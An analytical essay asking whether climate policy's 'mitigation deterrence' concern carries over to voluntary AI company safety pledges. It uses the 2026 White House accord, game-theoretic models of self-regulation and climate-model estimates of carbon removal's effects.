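# Does the Mitigation Deterrence Analogy Fit Voluntary AI Governance?

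## What the comparison with climate policy claims

Mitigation deterrence is the worry in climate policy that governments and companies will cut greenhouse gas emissions less, or later, if another remedy for climate change seems possible, even a distant one. Climate researchers use "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions at their source, which is the main way to limit climate change. Two other kinds of measure could partly replace it. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for instance in new forests or with industrial plants that capture the gas. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, most prominently by spraying tiny particles into the stratosphere. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies similarly argue that the companies' public promises to behave safely give lawmakers a reason to put off laws that would require safe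 behavior.

In his book *Geoengineering*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner gives an example of the charge that geoengineering deters emissions cuts. In 2008, while the US Congress was fighting over a comprehensive climate bill, which later failed, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, published an op-ed that presented geoengineering as a reason not to pass such laws. But Wagner adds that "that's exactly what Gingrich would say", so the op-ed may have changed nothing.

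An AI example also involves a Speaker, Mike Johnson. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and senior executives of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" when a reporter asked whether it bound anyone. Johnson took part in the meeting. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, reports that he has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress have introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that evening that he pledged "steady hands" but did not promise legislation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, paraphrased the accord as "We agree not to be regulated," according to Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

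### Mitigation deterrence and moral hazard

In 2018, Markusson, McLaren and colleagues gave mitigation deterrence a deliberately broad definition, "the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" that arises when someone introduces or merely considers another climate intervention. They were writing about carbon removal and built on McLaren's earlier work on the solar geoengineering debate. They chose "prospect" over "outcome" because people can still act to avoid or reduce a prospect. This makes the definition useful for designing policy but the claim harder to test, since a year in which emissions cuts go ahead as planned does not refute a prospect.

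The definition covers both intended and unplanned effects, and it does not treat deterrence as inherently bad. If carbon removal did everything that the forgone emissions cuts would have done, without placing a greater burden on anyone, little would be lost. Deterrence does harm when the removal fails or arrives late, lacks the side benefits of emissions cuts, such as cleaner air, or shifts burdens onto people who did little to cause the problem.

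Many writers call this "moral hazard", a term from insurance for taking more risk because one is protected from the consequences. In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* (2013), the law professor Albert Lin argued that the prospect of geoengineering might similarly encourage the behaviour that causes climate change. People might burn more fuel, societies might move money from emissions cuts to schemes that turn out not to work, and political support for climate policy might fall. Lin thought geoengineering would likely undermine other climate efforts. He based this on psychology and evidence from other fields because he expected direct evidence to be hard to find.

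The insurance comparison is loose, because a driver with collision cover is actually insured, while Lin worries that the public might mistake geoengineering for a comprehensive insurance policy when it isn't one. Wagner and Christine Merk, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief from a 2018 Harvard workshop, call "moral hazard" a misnomer and prefer "crowding out". Wagner argues in *Geoengineering* that the concern is broader than moral hazard, because one action can crowd out another for many reasons, and also more specific, because the action at stake is cutting emissions. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) make a milder version of the point for an academic audience in *Green Moral Hazards*.

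"Crowding out" also fits AI better. A company's safety promise might persuade a legislator that a rule is unnecessary, or give an argument to a legislator who never wanted the rule, but it doesn't insure anyone against an accident. The opposite effect, crowding in, happens when the substitute raises support for the stronger measure or makes it easier to adopt. Wagner takes this possibility seriously for solar geoengineering, because such a drastic remedy may make the underlying problem look worse than people had thought.

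### From carbon removal to company pledges

The analogy pairs the parts like this:

| | Climate policy | AI governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger measure | Emissions cuts | Binding regulation |
| Substitute | Carbon removal or solar geoengineering | Company pledges |
| Feared effect | Smaller or later cuts | Weaker or later law |

Binding regulation means rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law obliges it to make or keep. In 2023, for example, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would let independent experts test their systems before release, protect trained models from theft and report publicly on capabilities and risks, according to *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Other pledges are policies that a single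 company writes for itself.

The middle row of the table contains a mismatch. Carbon removal and solar geoengineering are substitute technologies, meaning technical measures that could partly replace the measure they may weaken. A pledge is a substitute instrument, a form of governance that could replace another form of governance. Markusson, McLaren and colleagues took a broad view of deterrence and allowed that even one form of emissions cutting could deter another, as when a government waits for new clean-energy technology instead of building what already exists. But every case they had in mind was an intervention in the climate, and a promise to a president is not an intervention until someone keeps it.

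The closest climate counterpart of an AI pledge is a company's promise to cut its own emissions where a government might have passed a law. Carbon removal probably corresponds most closely to a technical measure in AI, such as better defences against the misuse of AI systems. The analogy therefore applies evidence about one kind of substitute to another, and a formal model of carbon removal may not describe AI pledges. The model could still be informative, but the shared vocabulary is no reason to assume that it is.

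### Four questions that decide what carries over

Whether a finding about climate technologies says anything about AI pledges depends on four things:

1. Does the substitute do the same work as what it replaces?
2. Who supplies it?
3. Was the stronger measure coming anyway?
4. What does delay cost?

Carbon removal is a fairly close substitute for emissions cuts if it works at scale, because both limit the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Solar geoengineering is a poorer substitute because it leaves the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans keep acidifying. Lin also notes that temperatures would rebound very fast if it stopped abruptly. In earlier work, McLaren located the danger in the gap between how good a substitute looks to decision makers and how good it is.

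Pledges have a different gap, because a pledge can use the same wording as a law and lack only its legal force. The 2026 accord is weaker than that even in its wording. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls, which is not a promise that a company could break. The article's author worked on enforceable agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The 2023 commitments were more detailed, and companies kept them unevenly as far as outsiders could tell. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour and found an average of 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for securing model weights, the numbers that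 make up a trained model, was 17%. A company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would score badly, so the figures are better evidence about accountability than about conduct.

Unlike carbon removal, a pledge can also turn into the stronger measure. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) asked companies to make "if-then" commitments (if a system shows a given dangerous capability, the company takes a given precaution) to cover the time until regulation is complete. Regulators would then draw on the best of these commitments when they wrote standards for everyone. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes aviation safety as having developed this way, from industry experience and voluntary standards into law. Even the signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. This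 isn't evidence that AI pledges will become law, but it does mean that they have a route to crowding in that climate technologies lack.

Much of the work on carbon removal and solar geoengineering comes from researchers who also want emissions cuts. Wagner and Merk still expect vested interests to exploit solar geoengineering. Markusson, McLaren and colleagues point out that carbon removal could spare investors from writing off fossil fuel assets, so they think it is a mistake to study deterrence only through the beliefs of individual decision makers and ignore who gains.

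The companies that write AI pledges are the same companies that a law would bind, so the party making the promise is also the party that gains from delay. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This makes the charge stronger than it is in the climate case. But some of these companies' leaders have also been asking for regulation. Two weeks before the accord, AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) named the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those who wanted more government oversight. They may not have been sincere, but a pledge alone does not establish what a company wanted from Congress.

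The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the pledge or the technology, and most of the disagreement is about it. Displacement means that a pledge prevents, delays or weakens a binding rule that would otherwise have come. Vacuum-filling, which looks identical on the day a pledge is signed, means that companies make the pledge where no binding rule was coming.

Reporting on the 2026 accord tends to suggest that it filled a vacuum at the federal level. AP described a president who was leading the opposition to regulation, a Speaker who largely deferred to him, and a Congress that had long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. A bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, which suggests that Congress can fail to regulate technology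 even without AI pledges. But Democrats were pressing for stronger action and members had bills ready, so the accord could still have displaced some regulation. Earlier pledges may also have helped to keep the vacuum open, and evidence about a single week in September cannot rule that out.

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so delaying emissions cuts by a year leaves gas in the air that somebody must later remove or live with. The harm from delaying AI rules depends on what companies build and release before a rule applies, whether a later rule can undo it, and whether the voluntary commitments standing in for a rule hold up in the meantime. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The report found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments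 before governments had a durable alternative in place. That resembles the bad outcome in climate policy, where governments ease off on emissions cuts and the carbon removal they counted on doesn't happen.

An early law can still be a bad one, though. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) reports that attempts to regulate deepfake pornography began only in 2019, years after it appeared, and were already too rigid for the ways people had started to use the technology. Fast change makes waiting more harmful, but it also makes rules go out of date sooner.

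### Earlier comparisons of climate and AI governance

Others have drawn lessons for AI from climate policy, mostly in essays and commentary. The Route Fifty article compares the two as products of many interconnected systems that nobody fully controls. illuminem's *How private tech companies are capturing constitutional power while regulators sleep* is closer to the criticism of voluntary pledges. It likens the absence of binding AI treaties to early failures in climate regulation and warns that sophisticated procedures can hide a lack of real accountability.

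*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, has the most to say on this comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. It offers five lessons from climate campaigning. Campaigners fixated on a single threshold as a cliff edge, wrote China off too early, relied too much on facts and fear, expected too much from crises, and treated adaptation, or adjusting to the warming already on its way, as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. The essayist thinks the hostility to adaptation was plainly a mistake, and suspects that people in AI safety may be repeating it by neglecting ways to make society more resilient to AI.

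If that is right, fear of a substitute can itself do damage. Lin tells the same history, in which policymakers went from avoiding the subject of adaptation to accepting it without question, but he finds it difficult to say what changed their minds. The history shows that the fear faded, but not whether talk of adaptation ever slowed emissions cuts.

The essayist also lists differences between the two cases. The most important for pledges is that climate change has billions of emitters, while advanced AI has, for now, a handful of leading developers. Six signatures can therefore cover much of the field, which no six emitters could do for the climate. If AI companies kept a pledge, it might achieve more of what a law would than a similar pledge on emissions could. Legislators might also see it as a more adequate substitute for the law.

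No published study appears to have tested whether a finding about mitigation deterrence holds for AI pledges and AI law. A good test would need legislatures that differ only in whether companies had made them promises. Such legislatures are hard to find because the largest AI companies make their promises in public, where every legislature can see them.

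## Why a substitute technology and a substitute policy work differently in theory

No direct test shows whether findings about carbon removal carry over to AI pledges, so theory is the next best guide. Two small examples show how the logic of the two cases differs. Their numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real policy. The published models that follow include factors the examples omit, such as lobbying, delay and private information about costs.

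### An example with carbon removal

Suppose a government wants 10 units less carbon dioxide in the air. The first emissions cuts are almost free, but the marginal cost (the cost of cutting one more unit) rises by 1 with each unit cut, so cutting all 10 units costs 50. The government also expects to be able to buy carbon removal at a flat price of 6 per unit.

The cheapest plan is to cut 6 units, the point at which another unit of cuts costs as much as a unit of removal, and to remove the remaining 4. The cuts cost 18 and the removal costs 24, for a total of 42. If all the removal works, the prospect of removal has deterred 4 units of cuts without harming the climate, and the government has saved 8. If half the removal fails, the government falls 2 units short.

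The shortfall comes from a mistaken expectation. If the government had known that only half of the removal would work, it would have put the cost of each working unit at 12. Even the last unit of cuts costs only 10, so the cheapest plan would have been to cut everything and remove nothing. In this example, a good enough forecast prevents all the harm. Climate scenarios rely on a similar cost comparison on a much larger scale.

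### An example with a pledge

Suppose a law would provide 10 units of control over a dangerous technology and a company's pledge provides 4. Lawmakers compare the control the law would give them with the control they think they already have. They multiply the gap by the stakes, *s*, which measure how much each missing unit matters to them, and pass the law if the result exceeds *K*, the political downside of passing it.

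Let *s* be 1. Without a pledge the gap is 10, so lawmakers pass the law whenever *K* is below 10. The pledge shrinks the gap to 6, so they pass the law only if *K* is below 6. The pledge therefore blocks the law only when *K* is at least 6 and below 10.

| Political cost *K* | Control without the pledge | Control with the pledge | Effect of the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | None, because the law passes anyway |
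| 7 | 10 | 4 | Displacement |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | Vacuum-filling |

More generally, if a law would give *L* units of control and lawmakers believe that the pledge gives *p*, displacement happens when

*s*(*L* − *p*) ≤ *K* < *sL*.

The right-hand side means that the law would have passed without the pledge, and the left-hand side means that it fails when the pledge is in place. The range of *K* in which the pledge matters has width *sp*, so a pledge that appears to provide more can block more laws. A pledge that seems to provide 4 units but really provides 1 blocks the same laws as one that really provides 4.

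A small change in the expected price of removal changes the climate plan only slightly, but a similarly small change in *K* can reduce control from 10 units to 4. The drop is this abrupt partly because the example allows only one law of a fixed size. Lawmakers who could pass a weaker bill would adjust more smoothly.

So far the company has pledged 4 units regardless of the politics. A strategic company that knew *K* would adjust its pledge to it. At *K* = 7 it would pledge only 3, because the remaining gap of 7 doesn't exceed the political cost. At *K* = 5 it would pledge 5, which would stop a law that a pledge of 4 could not. At *K* = 12 it would pledge nothing, because no law is coming. A company that makes a pledge when no law is coming must therefore either expect *K* to fall or have some other reason, such as pleasing its customers or staff, or believing in the pledge.

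The condition for displacement can be rearranged as *sp* ≥ *sL* − *K*, so a pledge blocks a law exactly when lawmakers value the pledge at least as much as the law minus its political cost. In the middle row of the table, where *K* = 7, the law is worth 3 to them and the pledge is worth 4, so they prefer the pledge even though it provides 6 fewer units of control. Whether the public should agree depends on what *K* consists of. If it is mostly the time and money needed to write a workable rule, the public bears that burden too and may be glad to avoid it. If *K* is mostly the anger of donors or a party leader, the public gives up 6 units of control to spare lawmakers that anger.

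A pledge can also change *K*. Suppose *K* is 12, so no law is coming, and the company carries out its pledge of 4, proving that a rule is workable. If this lowers *K* to 5, the remaining gap of 6 is large enough for the law to pass. The pledge has brought about a law that wouldn't otherwise have existed, which is called crowding in. This is hard to achieve because the pledge also shrinks the gap, so *K* has to fall below 6, when any fall below 10 would have been enough without the pledge.

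### Self-regulation to preempt a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed the strategic version of this argument for industrial pollution. Maxwell and colleagues had set the model out in a 1998 working paper as a game with three stages:

1. Identical firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers, who want less pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising themselves. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the law requires.
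3. The firms make and sell their products in competition with one another.

The model assumes that voluntary cuts are binding. For instance, a firm might build them into its plant or sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it produces.

The cost of organising works much like *K*. If it is high, consumers stay out of politics even when firms make no voluntary cuts in pollution, so firms make none. If it is somewhat lower, firms cut just enough pollution to keep consumers out, and they cut more as the cost falls. If it is very low, keeping consumers out may become so expensive that firms give up on voluntary cuts and fight over the law instead. So a company that makes no pledge may be confident no law is coming, or it may have decided it can't stop one.

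Maxwell and colleagues also find, more surprisingly, that when firms preempt a law, both consumers and firms end up better off than if the firms had done nothing and the two sides had fought over one. Voluntary cuts reduce what consumers could then win by lobbying, but by less than one unit for each unit firms cut. Consumers who lobbied after voluntary cuts would therefore end up with less pollution in total than if firms had made no cuts, and would also spend less on lobbying. Consumers who choose to accept the cuts and not lobby must be doing at least as well as that. The result requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

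If this holds for AI, a pledge could displace a law and still leave the public better off, which would be a serious problem for the usual criticism of pledges. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that voluntary cuts are binding. AI companies can weaken their pledges later, and the largest have already done so. The consumers in the model also see exactly what firms have done. And the law they would otherwise have fought for is fairly easy to improve on, because each consumer leaves some of the lobbying to others and the law ends up too weak.

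Firms also have a free-rider problem, since each would rather the others took the voluntary measures that hold off legislation. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms that coordinate can preempt legislation over a wider range of organising costs. Because there are so few leading AI developers, they can probably coordinate more easily than firms in most industries.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, although they described the chemicals as unregulated at the time. States with more conservation group members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the polluting industries. This supports the idea that a threat of regulation produces voluntary action, but it doesn't test whether that action then prevented a law.

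### Delay while a regulator waits

A pledge can also affect the law before anyone has made the pledge. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, studied a game between a firm, a regulator and activists in which anyone can move at any time. In the 2015 version, they assumed that the firm can regulate itself but can't later stop. The regulator can impose a rule instead, but this costs them both more than self-regulation would.

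When only the firm and the regulator are involved, both prefer self-regulation to an imposed rule, but the firm doesn't regulate itself at once. The regulator would wait if it were sure that the firm was about to act, and the firm would do nothing if it were sure that the regulator would wait. In equilibrium, neither can predict when the other will act. The firm regulates itself at a rate of *r*(*v* − *q*)/*q* per year, and the regulator imposes a rule at a rate of *rc*/*k* per year. Here *r* is the discount rate, *v* is the regulator's benefit from having the firm under control, *q* is the regulator's extra cost of imposing the rule itself, *c* is the firm's cost of regulating itself, and *k* is what an imposed rule adds to the firm's cost.

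Suppose the discount rate is 5%, *v* = 3, *q* = 1 and *c* equals *k*. The firm then acts at a rate of 10% a year and the regulator at 5%, so the average wait is nearly seven years and the chance that it ends in an imposed rule is one in three. If *q* doubles to 2, the average wait grows to more than 13 years and the chance of an imposed rule rises to two in three. The regulator is more likely to end up regulating even though it finds regulation more burdensome, because it is willing to keep waiting when the firm is unlikely to act, and the firm takes advantage of this.

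If the firm could not regulate itself, the regulator would impose the rule immediately. The possibility of self-regulation causes the whole delay, even though the firm has not yet promised anything. Compared with an immediate rule, the regulator is no better off, the firm gains, and the people the rule would protect lose. They get 75% of the value of an immediate rule with the first set of numbers and 60% with the second.

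The result reverses when there is no active regulator. The firm then regulates itself only because of a boycott or the threat of one, and the possibility of self-regulation helps the activists and hurts the firm. Egorov and Harstad's two versions correspond to the two sides of the argument over the counterfactual. A legislature with a bill ready to pass resembles the version with an active regulator, while the US Congress of September 2026 looks more like the version without one.

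The assumption that self-regulation is permanent matters as much here as it did for preemption. If a regulator waits years for a pledge and the company later withdraws it, the regulator has to start again, and the model doesn't include that loss.

### Voluntary action that invites a law

The preemption model assumes that everyone knows what a rule would cost. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, assumed instead that only firms know whether they can comply cheaply with a tougher standard. The government is well-meaning and wants that standard only if they can. One firm has an advantage in using the cleaner technology, so a tougher standard would hurt its rivals more. That firm may do more than the current rules require, to show the government that compliance is cheap. The government then toughens the standard for everyone.

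In the pledge example, the firm has lowered *K* by revealing what a rule would cost. This gives AI companies that are ahead on safety a reason to want a law, which may explain why the heads of some of these companies have called for regulation. But the signal in Denicolò's model is believable because the firm pays for it. A company that signs a one-page statement tells lawmakers almost nothing about the cost of a rule. If it ran independent tests before every release and published what they cost, lawmakers would learn much more.

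Such openness can backfire on the company. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, took into account that regulators can choose how strictly to enforce a law against each firm. They called self-regulation "a double-edged sword" because it may stop legislation, but if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from firms that have shown they can do more. In another summary of the paper, Maxwell describes a choice between blending in with the industry and stepping up. A firm that blends in reduces the threat of a law only a little but keeps its chance of lenient treatment if the law passes.

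A company that wants to hold off a law therefore has to watch both effects of its pledge. At *K* = 7, it offers 3 units and leaves a gap of 7, with no margin. If keeping the pledge shows lawmakers that a rule is easier than they had thought, and *K* falls to 6, they pass the law after all. This suggests that the company should prefer pledges that lawmakers notice easily but whose cost they can't easily estimate. This prediction would be worth checking against real pledges.

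### Enforced commitments in an AI race

Only one of these models is about AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whoever does best. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has won.

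Which behaviour is best depends on the risk. If developers who skip precautions move 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

- Below a disaster risk of about 33%, skipping precautions gives developers the best result as a group, and it is also what they end up doing.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone took precautions, but developers who skip them do better individually and others copy them.
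- Above about 78%, developers take precautions without any rule.

Penalizing everyone who skips precautions can help in the middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it discourages risks worth taking. A regulator may not know which zone applies until the technology is already in use.

Han and colleagues instead propose letting pairs of developers commit to safety and penalising only those who break the commitment. The penalty slows the offender down, and either the other developer or an outside institution can impose it. This works in the middle zone because developers willing to commit also skip precautions when their opponent refuses, so refusing doesn't give the opponent an advantage over a slower, safer rival. Unsafe behaviour became less common in the middle zone in most of the cases Han and colleagues tried, and worthwhile risk-taking survived in the low-risk zone. When penalties were weak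 relative to the burden of imposing them, some developers committed and then cheated.

This is encouraging for enforced commitments, but AI companies' pledges are mostly not enforced. Companies in the model choose whether to commit, but once they do, they can't opt out of the penalty. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the commitments, which would make them close to binding rules.

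The model is also of little use for understanding displacement, because its institution only punishes and never has to choose between accepting a pledge and passing a law. It counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If it also counted a disaster's harm to the public, the zone in which it is best to skip precautions would shrink, and the case against general rules would be weaker.

### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

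Carbon removal and emissions cuts are both measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne removed isn't always equivalent to a tonne cut, since a forest that stores carbon can burn down, but the two are close enough to calculate how many tonnes of cuts a plan replaces with removal. Pledges and laws have no such common unit. It is unclear how much control a company provides when it promises to let outsiders test its systems, or how much more a law would provide by fining companies that refuse. The pledge example assumed these amounts, but much of the dispute over AI pledges is about them.

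Better information would also help less with pledges than with removal. A correct forecast prevents the shortfall in the removal example, but in the pledge example at *K* = 7, the law fails even if every lawmaker knows that the pledge provides only 3 units. Misperception makes the problem worse, and it may be common. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

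Evidence about pledges is also hard to interpret because the supplier is strategic. Companies that want to prevent laws will make their largest pledges where laws are closest to passing. They will sometimes misjudge *K*, and some of those laws will pass anyway. A researcher comparing many legislatures might then find that large pledges tend to come before laws, even if every pledge had made a law less likely.

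Carbon removal also has strategic suppliers. Fossil fuel companies gain from any expectation that lets them keep selling fuel, and they can try to shape that expectation. Suppose an oil company persuades the government in the first example that removal will cost 3 per unit when it really costs 6. The government then cuts only 3 units and plans to remove 7. If all the removal works, the plan costs 46.5 instead of 42. If half of it fails, the shortfall is 3.5 units instead of 2.

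I think this reply is largely right — or rather, it is right about promises of removal.

 

An oil company that announces future carbon removal is making a pledge, and the preemption models may describe this case better than the removal example does. The announcement can work even if the company never removes anything, and it may be most useful to the company before it has to pay for an expensive removal plant.

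Anyone with the right equipment or land can supply carbon removal, including companies that don't sell oil, so a government can check one supplier's claims against another's prices. But only the AI company itself can pledge what it will do, so lawmakers who find its pledge too weak can't get a better one elsewhere.

The other difference is how the substitute can help the stronger measure. Cheap removal can make a climate target easier to adopt. For example, a government that will pay at most 45 for all 10 units rejects the target at a cost of 50 but accepts it if removal lowers the cost to 42. Unlike removal, which never becomes emissions cuts, a pledge can itself become the stronger measure if a government writes it into law.

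The two cases therefore differ in degree. A plant that already stores carbon dioxide is very different from an AI pledge, but an oil company's plan to build such plants in 20 years is quite similar to one. We should learn more about AI pledges from evidence on how people respond to promised carbon removal than from evidence on what working removal costs.

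## Model estimates of how far carbon removal delays emissions cuts

Most numerical estimates of mitigation deterrence come from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. A researcher sets a temperature target, and the model calculates the cheapest way to meet it.

### How the models swap cuts for removal

A temperature target implies a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit. Without carbon removal, every tonne emitted permanently uses up some of the budget. A model that includes removal can let emissions exceed the budget in the 2020s and take the excess out of the air in the 2070s. It can also let a sector that is expensive to clean up, such as aviation, keep emitting while removal elsewhere cancels out those emissions.

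Overspending the carbon budget looks cheap partly because these models discount the future, so a dollar spent later counts for less than one spent now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 45 years counts as about $22 today, so any cut that costs more than $22 a tonne now looks more expensive than waiting. At 1%, the same removal counts as $128, and many more cuts are worth making first.

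Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, used one model to calculate how much carbon removal delays emissions cuts. They allowed 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2018 and 2100, which gives a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to about 1.75 °C. Some runs included removal by new forests, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and power plants that burn crops and store the gas, while others included no removal. At a 5% discount rate, emissions in 2030 were 28.6 billion tonnes with removal and 12.1 billion without it. At a 1% rate, they were 20.1 billion with removal and 10.7 billion without it.

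All of these runs meet the same carbon budget, at costs that averaged about 1% of GDP over the century with removal and 3% without it. The difference in 2030 emissions counts as deterrence under the broad definition from 2018, but the model produces it by design, by comparing costs as in the earlier example with 10 units. The model can't show whether real governments do the same.

### Planning for removal that may not arrive

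In those runs, the plan for the 2020s is based on exact information about how much removal will be available decades later. Grant and colleagues then made the availability of removal uncertain until after 2030. With a 20% chance that removal would fail, the cheapest plan for limiting warming to 1.75 °C cut 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes, 17 billion lower than with guaranteed removal and practically the same as with no removal.

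This is a surprisingly strong reaction to a one-in-five risk, and it happens because the plan has to meet the target whether or not removal works. If emissions fall slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails, the model can no longer stay within the budget, so it has to cut emissions quickly from the start. A government that could accept slightly missing 1.75 °C would hedge less. The reaction was also weaker for a 2 °C target, which can still be met if removal fails, though doing so is expensive. The extra cut in 2030 ranged from 3 to 17 billion tonnes across the two targets, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

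Grant and colleagues also tried runs with less foresight. In one, each decade's plan relied on large-scale removal arriving in the next decade, but it never did. Emissions exceeded the 1.75 °C budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, which added about 0.3 °C of warming. In another, emissions fell as if removal would never exist, but it later became available. Removal then took an additional 825 billion tonnes out of the air and brought warming in 2100 to about 1.2 °C. This cost about 20% more than meeting the original target without removal.

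### McLaren's worst case

In 2020 Duncan McLaren estimated the extra carbon that deterrence could leave in the air by 2100. His highest estimate corresponded to 1.4 °C of extra warming, a figure that *Attractions of delay*, by McLaren, Willis and colleagues, repeats as a worst case. He distinguished three types of deterrence. His estimates are in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, each equivalent to about 3.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide.

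**Substitution and failure** means that planners count on removal in place of cuts, and the removal doesn't happen. McLaren began with the 71–281 gigatonnes of removal in 1.5 °C scenarios compiled by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. He assumed that 70% of this removal, or 50–197 gigatonnes, replaces cuts. He based that share on scenarios with exceptionally ambitious cuts and on studies that ran the same model with and without removal. He then raised the upper end to 229 gigatonnes because a newer study, which included machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, used up to 327 gigatonnes of removal. The calculation assumes that none of the removal works. McLaren admits that this may seem unlikely, but points out that fusion power has been described as decades away for decades.

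**Rebounds** are emissions that removal itself causes, and he put them at 25–134 gigatonnes. Oil companies can pump captured carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil. Producing each extra barrel this way stores about 82 kg of carbon underground but, on the higher estimate, leads to 155 kg of emissions. Over 1,070 billion barrels, the difference comes to nearly 80 gigatonnes. Converting land to energy crops could add up to 55 gigatonnes more.

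**Imagined offsets** happen when several parties skip emissions cuts because they are all counting on the same carbon removal. In McLaren's example, volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the landowner and a company that buys the carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. To estimate this effect, he started with the 543 gigatonnes of emissions cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because advocates often say removal will be cheaper than that. He subtracted the emissions that the 1.5 °C budget still allows (80–176 gigatonnes) and the removal in the IPCC scenarios (71–281 gigatonnes), and counted the remaining 182–297 gigatonnes as at risk.

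That last range pairs the smallest budget with the most removal and the largest budget with the least. This is reasonable, since a tighter budget needs more removal, but pairing them the other way would give 86–392. The three types also partly offset one another, because plans with more removal leave fewer expensive cuts to lose:

| Gigatonnes of carbon by 2100 | Little removal promised | Much removal promised |
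| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 182 |
| Total (rounded) | 371 | 545 |

McLaren converted carbon into warming using the IPCC's range of 0.73–2.57 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes. The middle value, 1.65 °C, gives 0.6–0.9 °C of extra warming, and the top value gives 0.9–1.4 °C. The 1.4 °C figure therefore assumes both the larger carbon total and the most sensitive climate in the range. It also assumes that companies build enough removal plants to cause the rebounds before removal fails, because only plants that get built can force out oil. McLaren notes this tension and says the full combination may be unlikely.

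The overshoot of 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in Grant and colleagues' run equals about 110 billion tonnes of carbon, which is well inside McLaren's range for substitution and failure. The two estimates are therefore compatible on the part that comes most directly from the models. Imagined offsets, which make up 80% of the total in the left-hand column, are the weakest part because they rely on a price threshold rather than observations of how people behave.

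McLaren aptly called his totals "carbon at risk". Like the total value of the houses on a flood plain, they measure exposure rather than expected damage. Markusson and colleagues (2026) are less careful in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, where they write that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3–1.5 °C. The sources they cite, McLaren's estimate and Grant and colleagues' model, both describe what would happen if removal failed in the future.

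### How much removal governments have promised

Both estimates assume that plans rely on a lot of carbon dioxide removal (CDR), but governments have so far promised fairly little. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares national pledges with scenarios with very ambitious emissions cuts in which warming returns to 1.5 °C by the end of the century.

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
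| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal in national pledges | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Removal in the median scenario | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Gap (rounded) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026), the wider assessment by Edwards, Geden and colleagues that includes this chapter, puts current removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or 5% of gross carbon dioxide emissions. Forests and soils account for almost all of it, and newer methods for only 0.002 billion tonnes. The pledges for 2050 therefore add about 1.4 billion tonnes a year to current removal, or roughly 3% of today's emissions. Even if every added tonne replaced a tonne of emissions cuts, the effect would be far smaller than the swap in Grant and colleagues' model.

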